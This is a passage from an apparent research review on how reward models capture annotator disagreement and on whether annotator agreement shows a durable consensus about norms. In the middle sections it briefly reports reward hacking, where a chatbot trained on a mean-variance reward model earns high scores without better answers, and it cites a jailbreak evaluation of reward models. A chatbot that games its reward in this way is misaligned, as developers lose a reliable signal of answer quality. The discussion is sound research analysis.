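| Bradley-Terry, all labels | 0.438 | 0.489 | 64.8% | 67.8% |
| Mean-variance, 2023 version | 0.549 | 0.573 | 53.3% | 57.4% |
| Mean-variance, Zhang and colleagues | 0.615 | 0.582 | 66.4% | 68.4% |
| Five-point classifier | not applicable | 0.648 | not applicable | 65.9% |

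The new mean-variance model detects disagreement better than the single-score models without losing accuracy. It also does better than the 2023 version, which ignored ties and treated slight and significant preferences alike. But an AUROC of 0.615 or 0.648 still indicates weak detection.

An AUROC of 0.615 is weak. Suppose a developer sets the cut-off so that the model wrongly flags 10 per cent of the pairs without a strong split. If its disagreement scores follow bell curves of equal width for both kinds of pair, the model will catch about 19 per cent of the strongly divided ones. About 110 in every 1,000 MultiPref pairs strongly divide annotators, so the model would flag about 21 of these and 89 others. Safety was a cause of disagreement in 16 per cent of the diverging pairs that Zhang and colleagues coded. If the same share applies here, only three or four of the 110 flagged pairs would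 involve a strong disagreement about safety.

### What binary choices leave undetermined

The spread that a model learns may also have no clear meaning. If annotators only choose between A and B, and their rewards for the two answers are independent, a mean-variance model predicts

P(A over B) = Φ((μA − μB) / √(σA² + σB²))

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. A mean gap of 0.25 with a combined standard deviation of 1 gives Φ(0.25), or about 60 per cent. So does a gap of 1 with a standard deviation of 4. In the first case the answers are close in quality and opinions of them vary little. In the second, opinions vary enormously. Binary choices fix only the ratio of the mean gap to the spread, so even unlimited labels on this pair couldn't tell the two cases apart.

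The same problem affects a whole dataset. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) proves that multiplying every mean and standard deviation by the same positive number leaves all predicted choices unchanged. In the paper's experiments, the means and spreads of an ordinary mean-variance model were also strongly correlated, so the spread was not a separate measure of disagreement.

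Graded labels provide some of the missing information. With Zhang and colleagues' cut-offs, the predicted share of annotators who call one answer or the other significantly better is about 15 per cent for the gap of 0.25 and about 72 per cent for the gap of 1 with the larger spread. However, many preference datasets record only the choice, and graded comparisons can't show whether an answer is good in itself.

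Fang and colleagues address this with *anchor labels*, which record whether each answer clears a low and a high bar for quality. Let the bars be t₁ and t₂, and let q₁ and q₂ be the probabilities that the answer clears them. Writing z₁ and z₂ for the points on a standard bell curve that correspond to these probabilities, the spread and mean follow directly:

σ = (t₂ − t₁) / (z₁ − z₂)

μ = t₁ + σz₁

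Suppose the bars are at −1 and 1. If an answer has an 84 per cent chance of clearing the low bar and a 16 per cent chance of clearing the high one, z₁ is 1 and z₂ is −1, which gives a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the chances are 69 and 31 per cent, the mean is still 0, but the standard deviation is 2. People are more likely to find the second answer very good or very bad.

With a small Llama model trained on MultiPref, the anchors raised accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, from 73.2 per cent for the ordinary mean-variance model to between 78.4 and 82.1 per cent. Results were less favourable on a second benchmark, PPE-P, where a Bradley-Terry model trained on the same pairs scored 59.3 per cent and one of the anchored versions scored 58.2 per cent. When the researchers used the reward models to train a chatbot further, the anchored versions remained stable,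 but the ordinary mean-variance model soon led to *reward hacking*, in which the chatbot earns high scores without giving better answers. The researchers judged quality in this experiment with another reward model, not with people.

These results don't show that anchors help a model to predict human disagreement. The anchor labels came from an existing reward model or from language models acting as judges, so they record how a machine rated each answer, not how much people's ratings varied. Some of the gain in accuracy may come from what the judging models had already learned about good answers. Fang and colleagues' main experiments measured accuracy and the quality of predicted probabilities, but not how well the model detected pairs that divided annotators. Their method would be more relevant to contested norms if several people said whether each answer was acceptable and whether it was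 good.

Even a correctly measured spread doesn't show whether people hold firm views. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) show in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, without assuming bell curves, that an even split can come from wavering annotators, from two firm camps, or from annotators who all think neither answer is better and choose at random because the form requires a choice. If each label comes from a different anonymous person, no statistical test can reliably distinguish these three situations.

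Asking the same people twice helps. Saravanan and colleagues define *persistent disagreement* as the part that comes from stable differences between people, and prove that

persistent disagreement = 2 × (disagreement between people − disagreement within a person)

Here, disagreement between people is the chance that two annotators choose different answers, and disagreement within a person is the chance that one annotator chooses differently the second time. On a pair that splits 60 to 40, two randomly chosen people disagree 48 per cent of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4). If individuals also contradict themselves 48 per cent of the time, persistent disagreement is zero, and the split comes entirely from people changing their answers. If nobody changes their answer, persistent disagreement is 0.96, the highest value this split allows.

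The form also needs a "neither" option to detect hidden ties. All three situations can be told apart only with both repeated questions and this option. The proof assumes that a person's two answers are independent given their stable views, which would fail if annotators remembered their first choice. A persistent disagreement also need not concern a norm, since someone who likes short answers will probably choose the short one again.

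### Distributions with more than one peak

A bell curve has only one peak, so it can't represent a population in which half the people rate an answer very low and half rate it very high. Models that predict a probability for each rating can. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes *ordinal* reward models, which learn these probabilities from preference pairs. The chance that answer A beats answer B is then the total probability of all combinations in which A's rating is higher.

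Chen and colleagues say that a model of this kind can capture disagreement among annotators because its predictions can have several peaks. That is possible, but the training objective doesn't guarantee it. By their analysis, each label pushes the chosen answer towards the top of the scale and the rejected one towards the bottom. An answer with only one label can get a second peak only if the model has seen conflicting labels for similar answers.

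*Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) also allows the distribution of ratings to take any shape, using a technique borrowed from image generation. A language model first turns the request and answer into a list of numbers. A smaller network then starts from a random reward and uses those numbers to remove the noise in steps until it reaches a plausible rating. Repeating this 32 times from different random starts gives a sample of the ratings the answer might receive.

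The researchers compared these samples with repeated human ratings in HelpSteer2, on a scale from 0 to 4. Their main measure, the Wasserstein distance, is the average distance the predicted ratings would have to move to match the human ones. For helpfulness, the diffusion model scored 0.80, compared with 1.03 for a baseline that predicted the same overall distribution for every answer. An average error of 0.8 is still large on a scale that spans only four points. For correctness, the diffusion model had the smaller distance (0.85, compared with 1.02), but the baseline was slightly better on the other two measures.

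The model was more likely to predict separate peaks when people disagreed more. For helpfulness, it did so for 37.6 per cent of answers whose human ratings differed by no more than one point, 55.5 per cent of those whose ratings differed by at least two, and 63.2 per cent of those with both low and high ratings. But selecting answers with separate peaks is only slightly better than selecting at random for finding answers that people disagree about. Ratings differed by at least two points on 43 per cent of all answers, and these figures imply that they did so on about 53 per cent of answers with separate predicted peaks.

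Wang and colleagues also found that annotators' harmlessness labels were fully consistent on 87 per cent of MultiPref examples. Harmlessness is the criterion closest to a moral norm, so such data contains relatively few moral disagreements and many about what is helpful. A model trained on it could learn to predict disagreement in general while learning little about contested norms.

### Predicting each annotator's label

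Another approach is to predict how particular people would label an item and then measure the spread of those predictions. The model receives the text and information about the annotator, such as age, ethnicity or previous answers. Unlike a single measure of spread, this can show who is likely to be on each side. Researchers have mostly used it to classify offensive or unsafe text, but a developer could apply it to chatbot answers too.

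*When the Majority is Wrong* (Fleisig et al., 2023) describes a model that predicts how individual annotators will rate offensive text. It was 22 per cent better than the baseline at predicting individual ratings and 33 per cent better at predicting the variance among annotators. The model also predicted which group a text was about and flagged the text if that group's opinion was likely to differ from the majority's. The flag can draw attention to a small minority with a direct stake in the question, even when the overall variance is low. Annotators' race, use of social media and opinions about toxic content online worked about as well for prediction as a full demographic profile.

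Later models use demographic information more selectively. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (Xu, Derricks and colleagues) presents a model that sends each item through different parts of a network depending on the annotator's demographic group. The model was competitive across groups and did especially well on datasets with high disagreement. *Learning Who Disagrees* (Shetty, Weerasooriya and colleagues, 2026) presents DiADEM, which learns how much weight to give each demographic characteristic. Its training also penalizes it for predicting the wrong amount of disagreement about an item, so it can't do well just by getting the average rating right.

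On DICES, the dataset of provocative conversations with a chatbot, DiADEM's predictions of disagreement had a correlation of 0.75 with the actual disagreement, so they account for about 56 per cent of the variance in disagreement between conversations. DiADEM substantially outperformed language models acting as judges, even when those models reasoned step by step. Its correlation is much more encouraging than the results on general preference pairs, although it isn't directly comparable with an AUROC. Dozens of annotators answered questions about safety for each DICES conversation, so both the labels and the task are better suited to predicting disagreement.

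The result doesn't show that demographic traits explain most disagreements. In PluriHarms, demographic and psychological traits together explained only a small part of the variation in ratings. A model may predict whether a conversation will divide people largely from the conversation's content, and still be poor at predicting which side a particular person will take.

Annotators with unusual views are also the hardest to predict. *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (2026) tested several annotator-conditioned models and compared their errors across annotators. The normalised squared error was about 0.025 higher for annotators who disagreed with others one standard deviation more than average, which is an increase of about 250 in squared error on a scale from 0 to 100. If the typical error were 20 points (a squared error of 400), it would rise to about 25 points. Disagreement mattered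 even though the researchers had expected the models to do worst on annotators with little training data. This is a serious weakness in a flag for contested norms, which is meant to anticipate dissent.

### What a developer can do with a flag

The simplest response to disagreement is to collect more labels. Saravanan and colleagues simulated a developer who had to decide whether to treat a split among annotators as noise, give different users different answers, or ask for more information. With 512 anonymous choices per question, the developer did little better than chance. Repeating questions to the same annotators identified persistent disagreement, and offering a "neither" option identified hidden ties. The developer reliably chose correctly only when the data included both. The simulated data matched the theory's assumptions exactly, so real annotators would be harder to classify. The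 first few extra labels on a flagged answer should nevertheless include some from people who have already judged it.

Developers can also use a flag to decide when not to trust the reward model. Wang and colleagues set aside the 30 per cent of comparisons about which their diffusion model was least certain. On the rest, accuracy rose from 80.8 to 88.1 per cent for helpfulness and from 74.0 to 78.5 per cent for harmlessness. This supports sending uncertain cases to people, but it does not test whether the method finds contested norms. The same method improved the model's selection of answers to mathematics problems from 50.8 to 57.0 per cent, where the uncertain cases are presumably just difficult.

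Another option is to lower an answer's reward when the predicted spread is large. Siththaranjan and colleagues tried this on *jailbreaks*, requests written to get around a chatbot's safety training. The table shows how often each reward model scored the harmful answer higher and how accurate it was on ordinary requests for help.

| Reward model, trained on helpfulness and harmlessness labels | Preferred the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
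|---|---|---|
| Single score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean-variance, no penalty | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean-variance, penalty for spread | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical, no penalty | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, penalty for spread | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The penalty works because helpfulness labels favour an answer that complies with a harmful request, while harmlessness labels count against it. The answer's scores are therefore widely spread, and it loses more reward than a safe refusal. Without the penalty, both distributional models did worse than the single-score model, so the improvement over standard practice is smaller than the drop within each pair of rows.

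The benefits have been smaller on ordinary benchmarks. Wang and colleagues subtracted 0.4 standard deviations from each answer's mean reward and chose the highest-scoring of 32 answers. Accuracy rose from 57.64 to 57.80 per cent. With three answers to choose from, accuracy on harmlessness rose from 62.5 to 62.8 per cent. Fang and colleagues also got better results when they scored answers by a low point on the predicted distribution rather than by the mean, though the evaluation again relied on another reward model.

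Penalising spread also settles some moral disputes in favour of whoever objects. Suppose 80 people in 100 would give an answer a reward of 2 and the other 20 would give it −2. The mean reward is 1.2 and the standard deviation is 1.6, so the penalty that Wang and colleagues used lowers the answer's score to 0.56. A bland alternative that everyone rates 0.7 would then win, even though 80 per cent of people prefer the first answer. That may be sensible if the minority fears serious harm, but it is harder to defend if they object because the answer treats women or gay people as equals.

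A milder response is to stop training on the disputed answer. *Judging the Judges* (2026) applies this to a training method in which a chatbot writes several answers to a request and learns from how each scores compared with the group's average. If two judges' ratings of an answer differ by more than a set amount, the paper's version replaces that answer's reward with the average of the others, so training neither encourages nor discourages it. The judges are language models, and they may agree on a question that divides people. Replacing the reward also doesn't make the chatbot neutral, because the chatbot keeps whatever tendency it had before.

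The chatbot could instead present several views. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) distinguishes three ways to do this. A chatbot can describe the range of positions people hold, follow a perspective the user specifies, or give different answers as often as people in some population would. On whether a city should expand car-free streets, it could lay out the main positions, argue from the needs of people with limited mobility, or give each answer as often as survey respondents did. A flag could signal when to present several views, but not which population's views to represent. A model can also predict the overall split correctly while misrepresenting the groups within it. If 80 per cent of one group and 20 per cent of another equally large group support a proposal, a model that swaps the two figures will still predict the correct overall support of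 50 per cent.

A developer can represent disagreement by training a set of reward models instead of one. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025), Halpern, Micha and colleagues require the share of models that score answer A above answer B to match the share of annotators who prefer A. They prove that a fairly small set can come close, with the number of models growing in proportion to one over the permitted error. The developer doesn't have to train a separate model for every annotator or sort annotators into groups. But a set that matches a 60 to 40 split represents it as two opposed camps, even if every annotator was unsure.

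Presenting several views works better for questions of opinion than for decisions about what the chatbot should do. When a user asks for help designing a game about overthrowing the US government, the chatbot must either help or not. A developer can refer such cases to the people responsible for policy, or to a representative panel with the authority to decide, and then apply the decision consistently.

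Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that a weak flag can help find these cases if people read only the highest-scoring items. They applied their five-point classifier to WildBench, a benchmark of real requests to chatbots, and read the 50 requests it ranked as most divisive. In 21 of them, some answers complied and others refused, and in 8 the request was unclear. The benchmark's automatic judge preferred the complying answer in all 21, so a developer might want people to review such cases. However, the researchers did not compare the 50 with a random sample, so their result doesn't show how much time the flag would save.

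### Whose disagreement the model predicts

Wu and Bodhwani warn that a reward model's uncertainty can reflect real disagreement or a lack of support in the data. The model could predict a wide spread for a request about a new medical technology because the training data contained nothing like it, even if everyone would agree about the answer. A developer can tell which is the case only by asking people.

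A narrow predicted spread is no safer as evidence that a norm is secure. The model estimates how the particular annotators a developer recruited at a particular time would have split. If they all rejected the list of ways to physically discipline a pet, the model will predict little disagreement about similar answers. Unless someone trains it on newer labels, it will make the same prediction twenty years later, whatever people believe by then. Annotators from another country or generation won't affect the prediction either if their labels were never in the data. Better modelling can bring the predicted spread closer to the one in the training labels, but those labels don't record what people will accept later.

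## What agreement among annotators shows about opinion today

Suppose all four annotators of the pair about disciplining pets had preferred the answer that rejects physical methods. A developer might conclude that a reward model can permanently penalise answers that recommend hitting animals. That conclusion takes five steps:

1. The annotators agree.
2. So the population agrees now.
3. So people hold the norm and do not merely report it.
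4. So the norm will last.
5. So a reward model may treat it as fixed.

The labels establish only the first step. The second and third steps are claims about present opinion, so researchers can check them with surveys and experiments without waiting to see how opinion changes.

### Small panels often miss a minority

If one person in five rejects a norm, a randomly chosen annotator has an 80 per cent chance of accepting it. The chance that four such annotators all accept it is 0.8^4, or about 41 per cent. The table gives the chance of unanimous acceptance for panels of different sizes, assuming random selection and no mistakes.

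| Share of people who reject the norm | 3 annotators | 4 annotators | 10 annotators | 50 annotators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 86% | 81% | 60% | 8% |
| 10% | 73% | 66% | 35% | 0.5% |
| 20% | 51% | 41% | 11% | under 0.1% |
| 40% | 22% | 13% | 0.6% | under 0.1% |

The two datasets that Zhang and colleagues studied have three to five annotators per pair, so a label can be unanimous even when many people would disagree with it. Four unanimous annotators can't rule out a majority against the norm. If 52 per cent of people rejected it, four random annotators would all accept it about 5 per cent of the time. To rule out dissent by one person in five at the usual 5 per cent level, a developer needs 14 unanimous annotators. Ruling out one in twenty takes 59, and one in a hundred takes 299.

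A developer who searches a dataset for items on which all annotators agree will also collect some contested norms. For example, if 99 per cent of people accepted half the norms in a dataset and 80 per cent accepted the other half, about 30 per cent of the items that all four of their annotators accepted would concern a norm that a fifth of people reject. With ten annotators per item, the figure would be 11 per cent.

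*Judging with Confidence* (2025) proves that the share of m annotators who choose an answer is an unbiased estimate of the population's share p, with variance p(1 − p)/m. If p is 0.8, the standard error is 20 percentage points with four annotators and 1.3 points with 1,000. The proof assumes that the developer draws annotators independently and at random from the population.

The opinions of small minorities are harder to estimate. *NUTMEG* (2025) tests a method for estimating subgroup opinions on simulated data, with 3 to 15 annotators per item and a minority of 10 to 50 per cent. The smaller the minority, the more annotators per item the method needed, partly because some items had no annotator from the minority. If the minority is a tenth of the pool, a random panel of three includes no one from it 73 per cent of the time, and a panel of 15 still includes no one from it 21 per cent of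 the time.

### Recruitment, training and filtering raise agreement

Developers rarely draw annotators at random from a population. *PADMÉ* (2026), a project on automatic judges of AI agents, used a panel of six people, all software engineers or computer science researchers at the authors' own company. Such a panel may be reasonable for judging agents against written criteria, but it couldn't show what the public accepts. Recruiting more people from the same company would only give a more precise estimate of opinion within that company.

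Malaysian survey data show how much agreement can depend on who is in the pool. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 survey of young people by the pollster Merdeka Center. Nationally, 49 per cent supported privileges for the Bumiputera (Malays and other indigenous groups), and 48 per cent favoured equal treatment across race and religion. Among Malay respondents, 73 per cent supported the privileges. At these rates, four randomly chosen young Malaysians would all support the privileges about 6 per cent of the time, and four randomly chosen young Malays about 28 per cent.

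Anyone who reuses a dataset may be unable to check for this problem. *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* (2025) reviewed datasets in which people judge how good an argument is. The dataset creators mostly chose annotators who were consistent with experts, had expertise themselves or knew the language well, and rarely recorded the annotators' political views. The creators of three datasets excluded annotators whose labels were inconsistent with other annotators' labels.

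Detailed guidelines can raise agreement among annotators without changing anyone's opinion. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (2021) describes an experiment in which three groups of 20 annotators labelled the same 200 posts. The first group said whether they personally felt each post was hateful, and their Fleiss' kappa was 0.20. A group with detailed guidelines reached 0.78, and a control group with little instruction reached 0.15.

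Agreement of 0.78 is a good result for a developer who wants a content policy applied consistently, but someone who used those labels to measure public opinion would see near-consensus on posts that divided the first group.

Filtering can have a similar effect. For Nvidia's preference dataset, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2*, report how agreement about helpfulness rose as they and their vendor improved the data. Weighted kappa was 0.465 at first. It reached 0.706 after they had clarified the guidelines, kept only the three annotations that agreed most for each answer, and removed people who consistently disagreed with others. They then dropped answers on which the remaining ratings still differed by more than two points, which raised kappa to 0.791. Overall, they excluded about half of all annotations. (The lower figure of 0.389 given earlier for HelpSteer2 comes from preferences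 that Zhang and colleagues calculated from the individual labels.)

Keeping only the three most similar annotations can filter out a lot of disagreement. If annotators chose between only two labels, at least three of any five would agree, so the rule would make every item with five annotators unanimous, even if the population were split exactly in half on it. HelpSteer2's five-point scale weakens this effect, and only answers with high initial disagreement received two extra annotators, but dissent is most likely on those answers.

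Many of the excluded annotations were probably careless, and removing them may well have improved the reward model. But Wang, Dong and colleagues acknowledge that differences can also come from subjectivity or individual preferences. Agreement in the filtered data can't show how much of the removed disagreement came from carelessness and how much from these other sources.

Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) used similar filters on a later dataset, *HelpSteer3-Preference*, and report a weighted kappa of 0.890. They attribute this agreement to strict recruitment, quality control and the removal of outliers and samples that divided annotators. They also filtered out potentially unsafe requests and answers before collecting preferences. The dataset therefore contains few questions on which moral disagreement is likely, so its high agreement is weak evidence of consensus about norms.

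Discarding texts that annotators disagree about is more worrying in a dataset about values. For *Towards Cross-lingual Values Judgment* (2026), two native speakers of each language judged whether texts were appropriate, and a third tried to reconcile any differences. If that failed, the researchers replaced the text. Some of the discarded texts were presumably just confusing, but others may have concerned norms that divide speakers of that language.

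It is unclear how often researchers remove dissent. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (2026), a survey of how people evaluate long texts written by language models, found that only 6 per cent of papers mentioned filtering data. About 30 per cent explained how disagreements were resolved, most often by majority vote. When a paper mentions neither, the researchers may have kept every label, or may not have described what they did.

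### Experts and a crowd disagree about safety

Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2023), in *All that Agrees Is Not Gold*, compared two sets of labels for 350 conversations from DICES, the dataset of provocative conversations with a chatbot. One set came from Google's trust and safety experts and the other from a varied group of 104 annotators. Developers call expert labels like these *gold labels* because they treat them as correct answers.

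The crowd's majority differed from the gold label on 34 per cent of conversations, and the crowd was usually more permissive. Agreement between individual annotators and the gold labels, corrected for chance, was low, at 0.20 on a scale where 1 is perfect. It was 0.40 for labels about political affiliation, 0.31 for harmful content and 0.13 for company policy. The crowd and the gold labellers cited company policy about equally often but tended to apply it to different conversations.

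In one conversation, a user asked why Asian people are "so scrawny". The chatbot said that it might not be the best one to ask, and asked why the user wanted to know. The gold label was "unsafe" because of bias, but 70 of the 104 annotators chose "safe". If a developer used this conversation as a test and kept only the annotators who matched the gold label, those remaining would all have called it unsafe, even though most of the original group called it safe. Such screening is realistic, since OpenAI selected annotators for InstructGPT partly by their agreement with its researchers.

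Opinion within the crowd also differed by racial and ethnic group. When a user proposed to "look for the lynching tree", the chatbot replied enthusiastically that it would be there when the user returned. This was called unsafe by 71 per cent of Black annotators, 70 per cent of Latine, 59 per cent of Asian and 44 per cent of White. At these rates, a panel of four Black annotators would unanimously choose "unsafe" 25 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for four White annotators. Each group had only 21 to 25 members, so the percentages are rough.

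Wang, Díaz and colleagues argue that the crowd's answers differ from the experts' gold labels because the two groups have different expertise, not because the crowd makes errors. Experts know the company's policies, while crowd annotators know from experience what they find harmful. The crowd is the better guide to public opinion, but it isn't a representative sample. The researchers recruited Americans in roughly equal numbers from 12 groups defined by age and ethnicity, which differ in size in the population. A developer would have to reweight the answers even to estimate opinion in the United States.

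### The form can create a single winner

A developer who asks people to choose the better of two answers will get a winner even if everyone finds both acceptable. Suppose 100 people would accept both a refusal to discuss hitting pets and advice on training them without force. If 90 find the advice slightly more useful, the recorded agreement is 90 per cent, which might suggest that people object to the refusal. If they instead split evenly over style, the pair looks contested although everyone shares the norm.

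HelpSteer3's form had no option for a tie between two valid answers. Annotators could choose one of three strengths of preference in either direction, or say that neither answer was valid. If opposing slight preferences averaged to zero, the developers kept the pair in the published data but didn't use it to train their reward models.

Comparisons can also produce higher agreement than separate ratings. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of aesthetic judgements, individual annotators' rankings correlated with the group's consensus at 0.78 to 0.92 when people compared pairs, and at 0.71 to 0.87 when they rated each item separately. Annotators' average ratings ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, which suggests they used the scale differently. A comparison removes that source of noise, but it would hide the view of a strict judge who found neither item acceptable.

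Chua and colleagues let people accept as many answers as they liked. They based their prompts on topics from Malaysian online discussions, such as showing solidarity with Gaza at work and using Malay in a private company. Three language models each answered every prompt. Three participants then marked each answer as acceptable or unacceptable and explained why. After quality checks, the data included 107 prompts and 20 participants from several ethnic groups.

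On 85 of the 107 prompts, or 79 per cent, at least two of the three participants accepted more than one answer. For the question about Gaza, all three accepted some practical advice, and two also accepted an answer that weighed moral principle against the user's career. A method that keeps only the most popular answer would discard the latter. It would also make the first-listed answers look dominant, because they won on 57 prompts, compared with 36 for the second-listed and 14 for the third. Yet a majority accepted the first-listed answer on 79 prompts, the second on 80 and the third on 73. Answers tied for first place on 44 prompts, so tie-breaking may explain part of the first position's lead.

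The figure of 79 per cent is close to what chance would produce. Participants accepted 625 of the 963 answers they judged, or 65 per cent. If each judgement were independent and had a 65 per cent chance of being favourable, 72 per cent of answers would win majority support, and about 80 per cent of prompts would have two or more such answers. The result therefore doesn't show that the accepted answers represented distinct cultural views, although participants' explanations suggest that some did.

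Panels of three are also too small to identify what most Malaysians accept. If only 40 per cent of people find an answer acceptable, at least two of three randomly chosen participants will still accept it 35 per cent of the time. When Chua and colleagues required all three participants to accept an answer, only 23 prompts had more than one accepted answer. They describe the study as a diagnostic test and make no claim about national opinion.

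They also suggest that a forced choice may produce the convergence it appears to measure. Their study didn't test this directly, since no participants had to choose a single answer. It does show that people often accept several answers when the form allows it, and data that records only the winning answer leaves this out.

### People can report a preference they do not hold

Even in a perfect sample of the public, people could give the same answers without sharing the same convictions. They may hide their real views, which can later make a norm collapse suddenly, or they may have had no view until someone asked. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues examine the second possibility in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), drawing on decades of research into surveys and decisions.

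A *non-attitude* is an answer from someone who has no real opinion on the question. People may give one to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. The political scientist Philip Converse described the problem in 1964, after finding that people's answers to some political questions correlated poorly with their later answers to the same questions. Adding a "don't know" option can greatly change a survey's results, which suggests that some of the opinions recorded without that option are not real.

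A *constructed preference* is one that a person forms while answering, from whatever considerations stand out at the time. For example, people choose differently when told that a treatment has a 90 per cent survival rate than when told that it has a 10 per cent mortality rate, even though the information is the same. Someone who prefers an answer in three contexts out of four still has a preference, though a weak one, and a single label doesn't show how easily a change of wording could reverse it.

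Random answers alone can't explain broad agreement. If ten people without opinions picked one of two labels at random, all ten would agree on average once in 512 attempts. Agreement becomes misleading when people without settled views respond to the same cue. Annotators judging the same pair normally see the same wording, so an alarming phrase or a polite tone could lead them all to choose the same label.

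Ghafouri and colleagues looked for unstable judgements in two datasets by finding cases where one annotator had rated two very similar items. They counted a pair of ratings as inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. In PRISM, a collection of people's ratings of chatbot answers, 136 of 683 pairs (19.9 per cent) were inconsistent. In PluriHarms, where people rated how harmful requests were, 240 of 673 pairs (35.7 per cent) were inconsistent.

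The PluriHarms figure overstates the problem, because many of the similar requests weren't equally harmful. In one pair, the first request concerned gaining the trust of children under 12 and the second that of teenagers aged 14 to 16, so different scores could be consistent. The researchers found real differences in harm in 392 of the 673 comparisons. On the other 281, which they considered equivalent, 16.7 per cent of the scores differed by more than 30 points.

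This narrower result comes from only three pairs of requests. Large differences were rare for harmless questions about the education of Goldman Sachs executives (5 per cent), but more common for questions about finding weaknesses in software (22 per cent) and overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls (24 per cent). The average harm score for the reactor request fell from 79.6 to 64.7 when the wording changed. One version mentioned ignoring alarms and the other mentioned maximising power output, so some people may have read them as different requests. Either way, agreement about one wording did not reliably predict how people would judge the other.

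In PRISM, Ghafouri and colleagues also classified 44 cases where someone had given very different scores to the same prompt and answer. They judged 25 to be non-attitudes, including ratings of 10, 50 and 100 for an ordinary greeting. Only four cases involved moral or political values, and they classified three of those as constructed preferences and one as a genuine but unsettled view. Their method made it unlikely that they would classify any of the four as a non-attitude, because a non-attitude had to concern something on which a real preference seemed implausible, so these cases provide little evidence about how often people lack opinions on moral questions.

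Unstable judgements can still change the result of a vote. In PluriHarms, annotators who were more consistent than average gave harm scores about 13 points higher than the rest. Removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority's verdict on 18.6 per cent of requests. It isn't clear that the new verdicts were better. Someone who rates almost every request near 100 will appear highly consistent, so the filter may favour people who find nearly everything harmful over those who distinguish between requests.

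People may also fail to notice when a form misreports their choice. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 people to choose between pairs of chatbot answers and explain their choices. On 200 occasions, the next page secretly showed the rejected answer as the one they had selected. They missed 91 per cent of these swaps. One participant chose an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the accuracy of the swapped answer, which wrongly described Lucifer as a planet.

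Participants who missed a swap may still have had a real preference. They may have trusted the form or forgotten the wording of two unfamiliar texts. Some of their explanations matched the answer they had actually chosen, so they had apparently remembered something. Wu cites earlier experiments on moral and political attitudes in which people noticed between a third and a half of the changes. People seem to know their own views better on such questions, though far from perfectly.

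These findings make step 3 less secure for some norms than for others. Most adults have probably thought about whether it is acceptable to hit a dog. Far fewer have considered whether a chatbot should help design a game about overthrowing a government, so first answers to that question are more likely to depend on its wording.

### How a survey could establish present consensus

A developer can answer most of these objections with a large, representative sample and a form that lets people respond freely. The developer first has to specify the population whose consensus it wants to measure, such as adults in Malaysia or users of a particular chatbot, and then sample it at random. If people who refuse to take part may hold different views, the developer also needs to follow up with some of them.

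The questions should separate the norm from the chatbot's behaviour. People could answer one question about whether it is acceptable to hit a dog during training, and another about whether a chatbot should describe how to do it. For each, they should be able to answer "acceptable", "unacceptable", "it depends" or "don't know", and explain their answer. When they judge several chatbot answers, they should be free to accept all of them or none.

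With 1,000 participants, unanimity is unrealistic because a few people will misclick. The developer should decide beforehand what counts as near-universal agreement, perhaps 95 per cent. If 970 of the 1,000 say that hitting a dog is unacceptable, the usual margin of error gives a range of about 96 to 98 per cent for the population. This margin accounts for chance in sampling but not for bias in who agreed to take part.

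High overall acceptance can hide dissent in a small group that the norm particularly affects. As calculated above, ruling out dissent by one person in twenty takes 59 unanimous answers. A random sample would need about 590 people to include 59 from a group that makes up a tenth of the population, so recruiting extra members of the group and reweighting the overall result is usually cheaper. The developer can use questions unrelated to the norm to identify and remove careless participants, but should never exclude someone for disagreeing with an expert or with the majority.

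Further checks can show whether people hold the norm they report. Ghafouri and colleagues list four signs of a genuine preference: it is stable over time, survives changes of wording, fits with related attitudes and predicts behaviour. The developer can test stability by asking the same people again, and test the effect of wording by giving random halves of the sample different versions of the question and comparing the results. Questions about similar cases test whether related attitudes fit, since someone who objects to hitting a dog should usually object to hitting a horse. Behaviour is harder to observe. An anonymous form can reduce the pressure to give a respectable answer but doesn't remove it.

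A developer could afford a survey like this for the few norms it plans to treat as settled, though not for every pair in its training data. MultiPref contains about 40,000 individual judgements, the same number that 1,000 people would give by answering 40 questions each.

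## Why a norm that nearly everyone accepts may not last

Suppose a developer runs such a survey and finds that 97 per cent of adults think it is wrong to hit a dog during training. People give the same answer months later and when the question is reworded. The first three steps of the inference then hold for this norm. Step 4, that the norm will last, is harder to support, because it concerns people who are still children or not yet born, and circumstances that nobody asked about.

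### What it means for a norm to be durable

A claim about durability must specify the norm, the population, the period, the level of support that counts as acceptance, and the conditions. One such claim is that in every year from 2026 to 2056, at least 90 per cent of adults living in the United States will say that hitting a dog during training is unacceptable, even as new generations replace older ones, and even if trainers find that hitting works faster than rewards. The norm's durability is the probability that this claim turns out to be true, which can change if any part of the claim changes.

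The exact norm matters because people can agree about conduct but disagree about how to respond to it. In January 1965 the polling company Gallup asked Americans about laws that made marriage between Black and white people a crime, and 48 per cent approved while 46 per cent disapproved. Yet when Gallup asked in 1968 about the marriages themselves, more than seven in ten disapproved. The population matters too, since only 21 per cent of Swedes disapproved of such marriages that year.

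Support for a norm can depend just as much on conditions. In 1972, 34 per cent of Americans disapproved of a married woman earning money if her husband could support her, and by 1982 the figure was 24 per cent, according to SSRIC, a social-science teaching organisation. In 1977, interviewers asked 1,530 people the General Social Survey's *feworkif* question, which added the condition that jobs were scarce, and 62 per cent disapproved. A developer who had measured only the unconditional norm would not have known how much support it would have in a recession.

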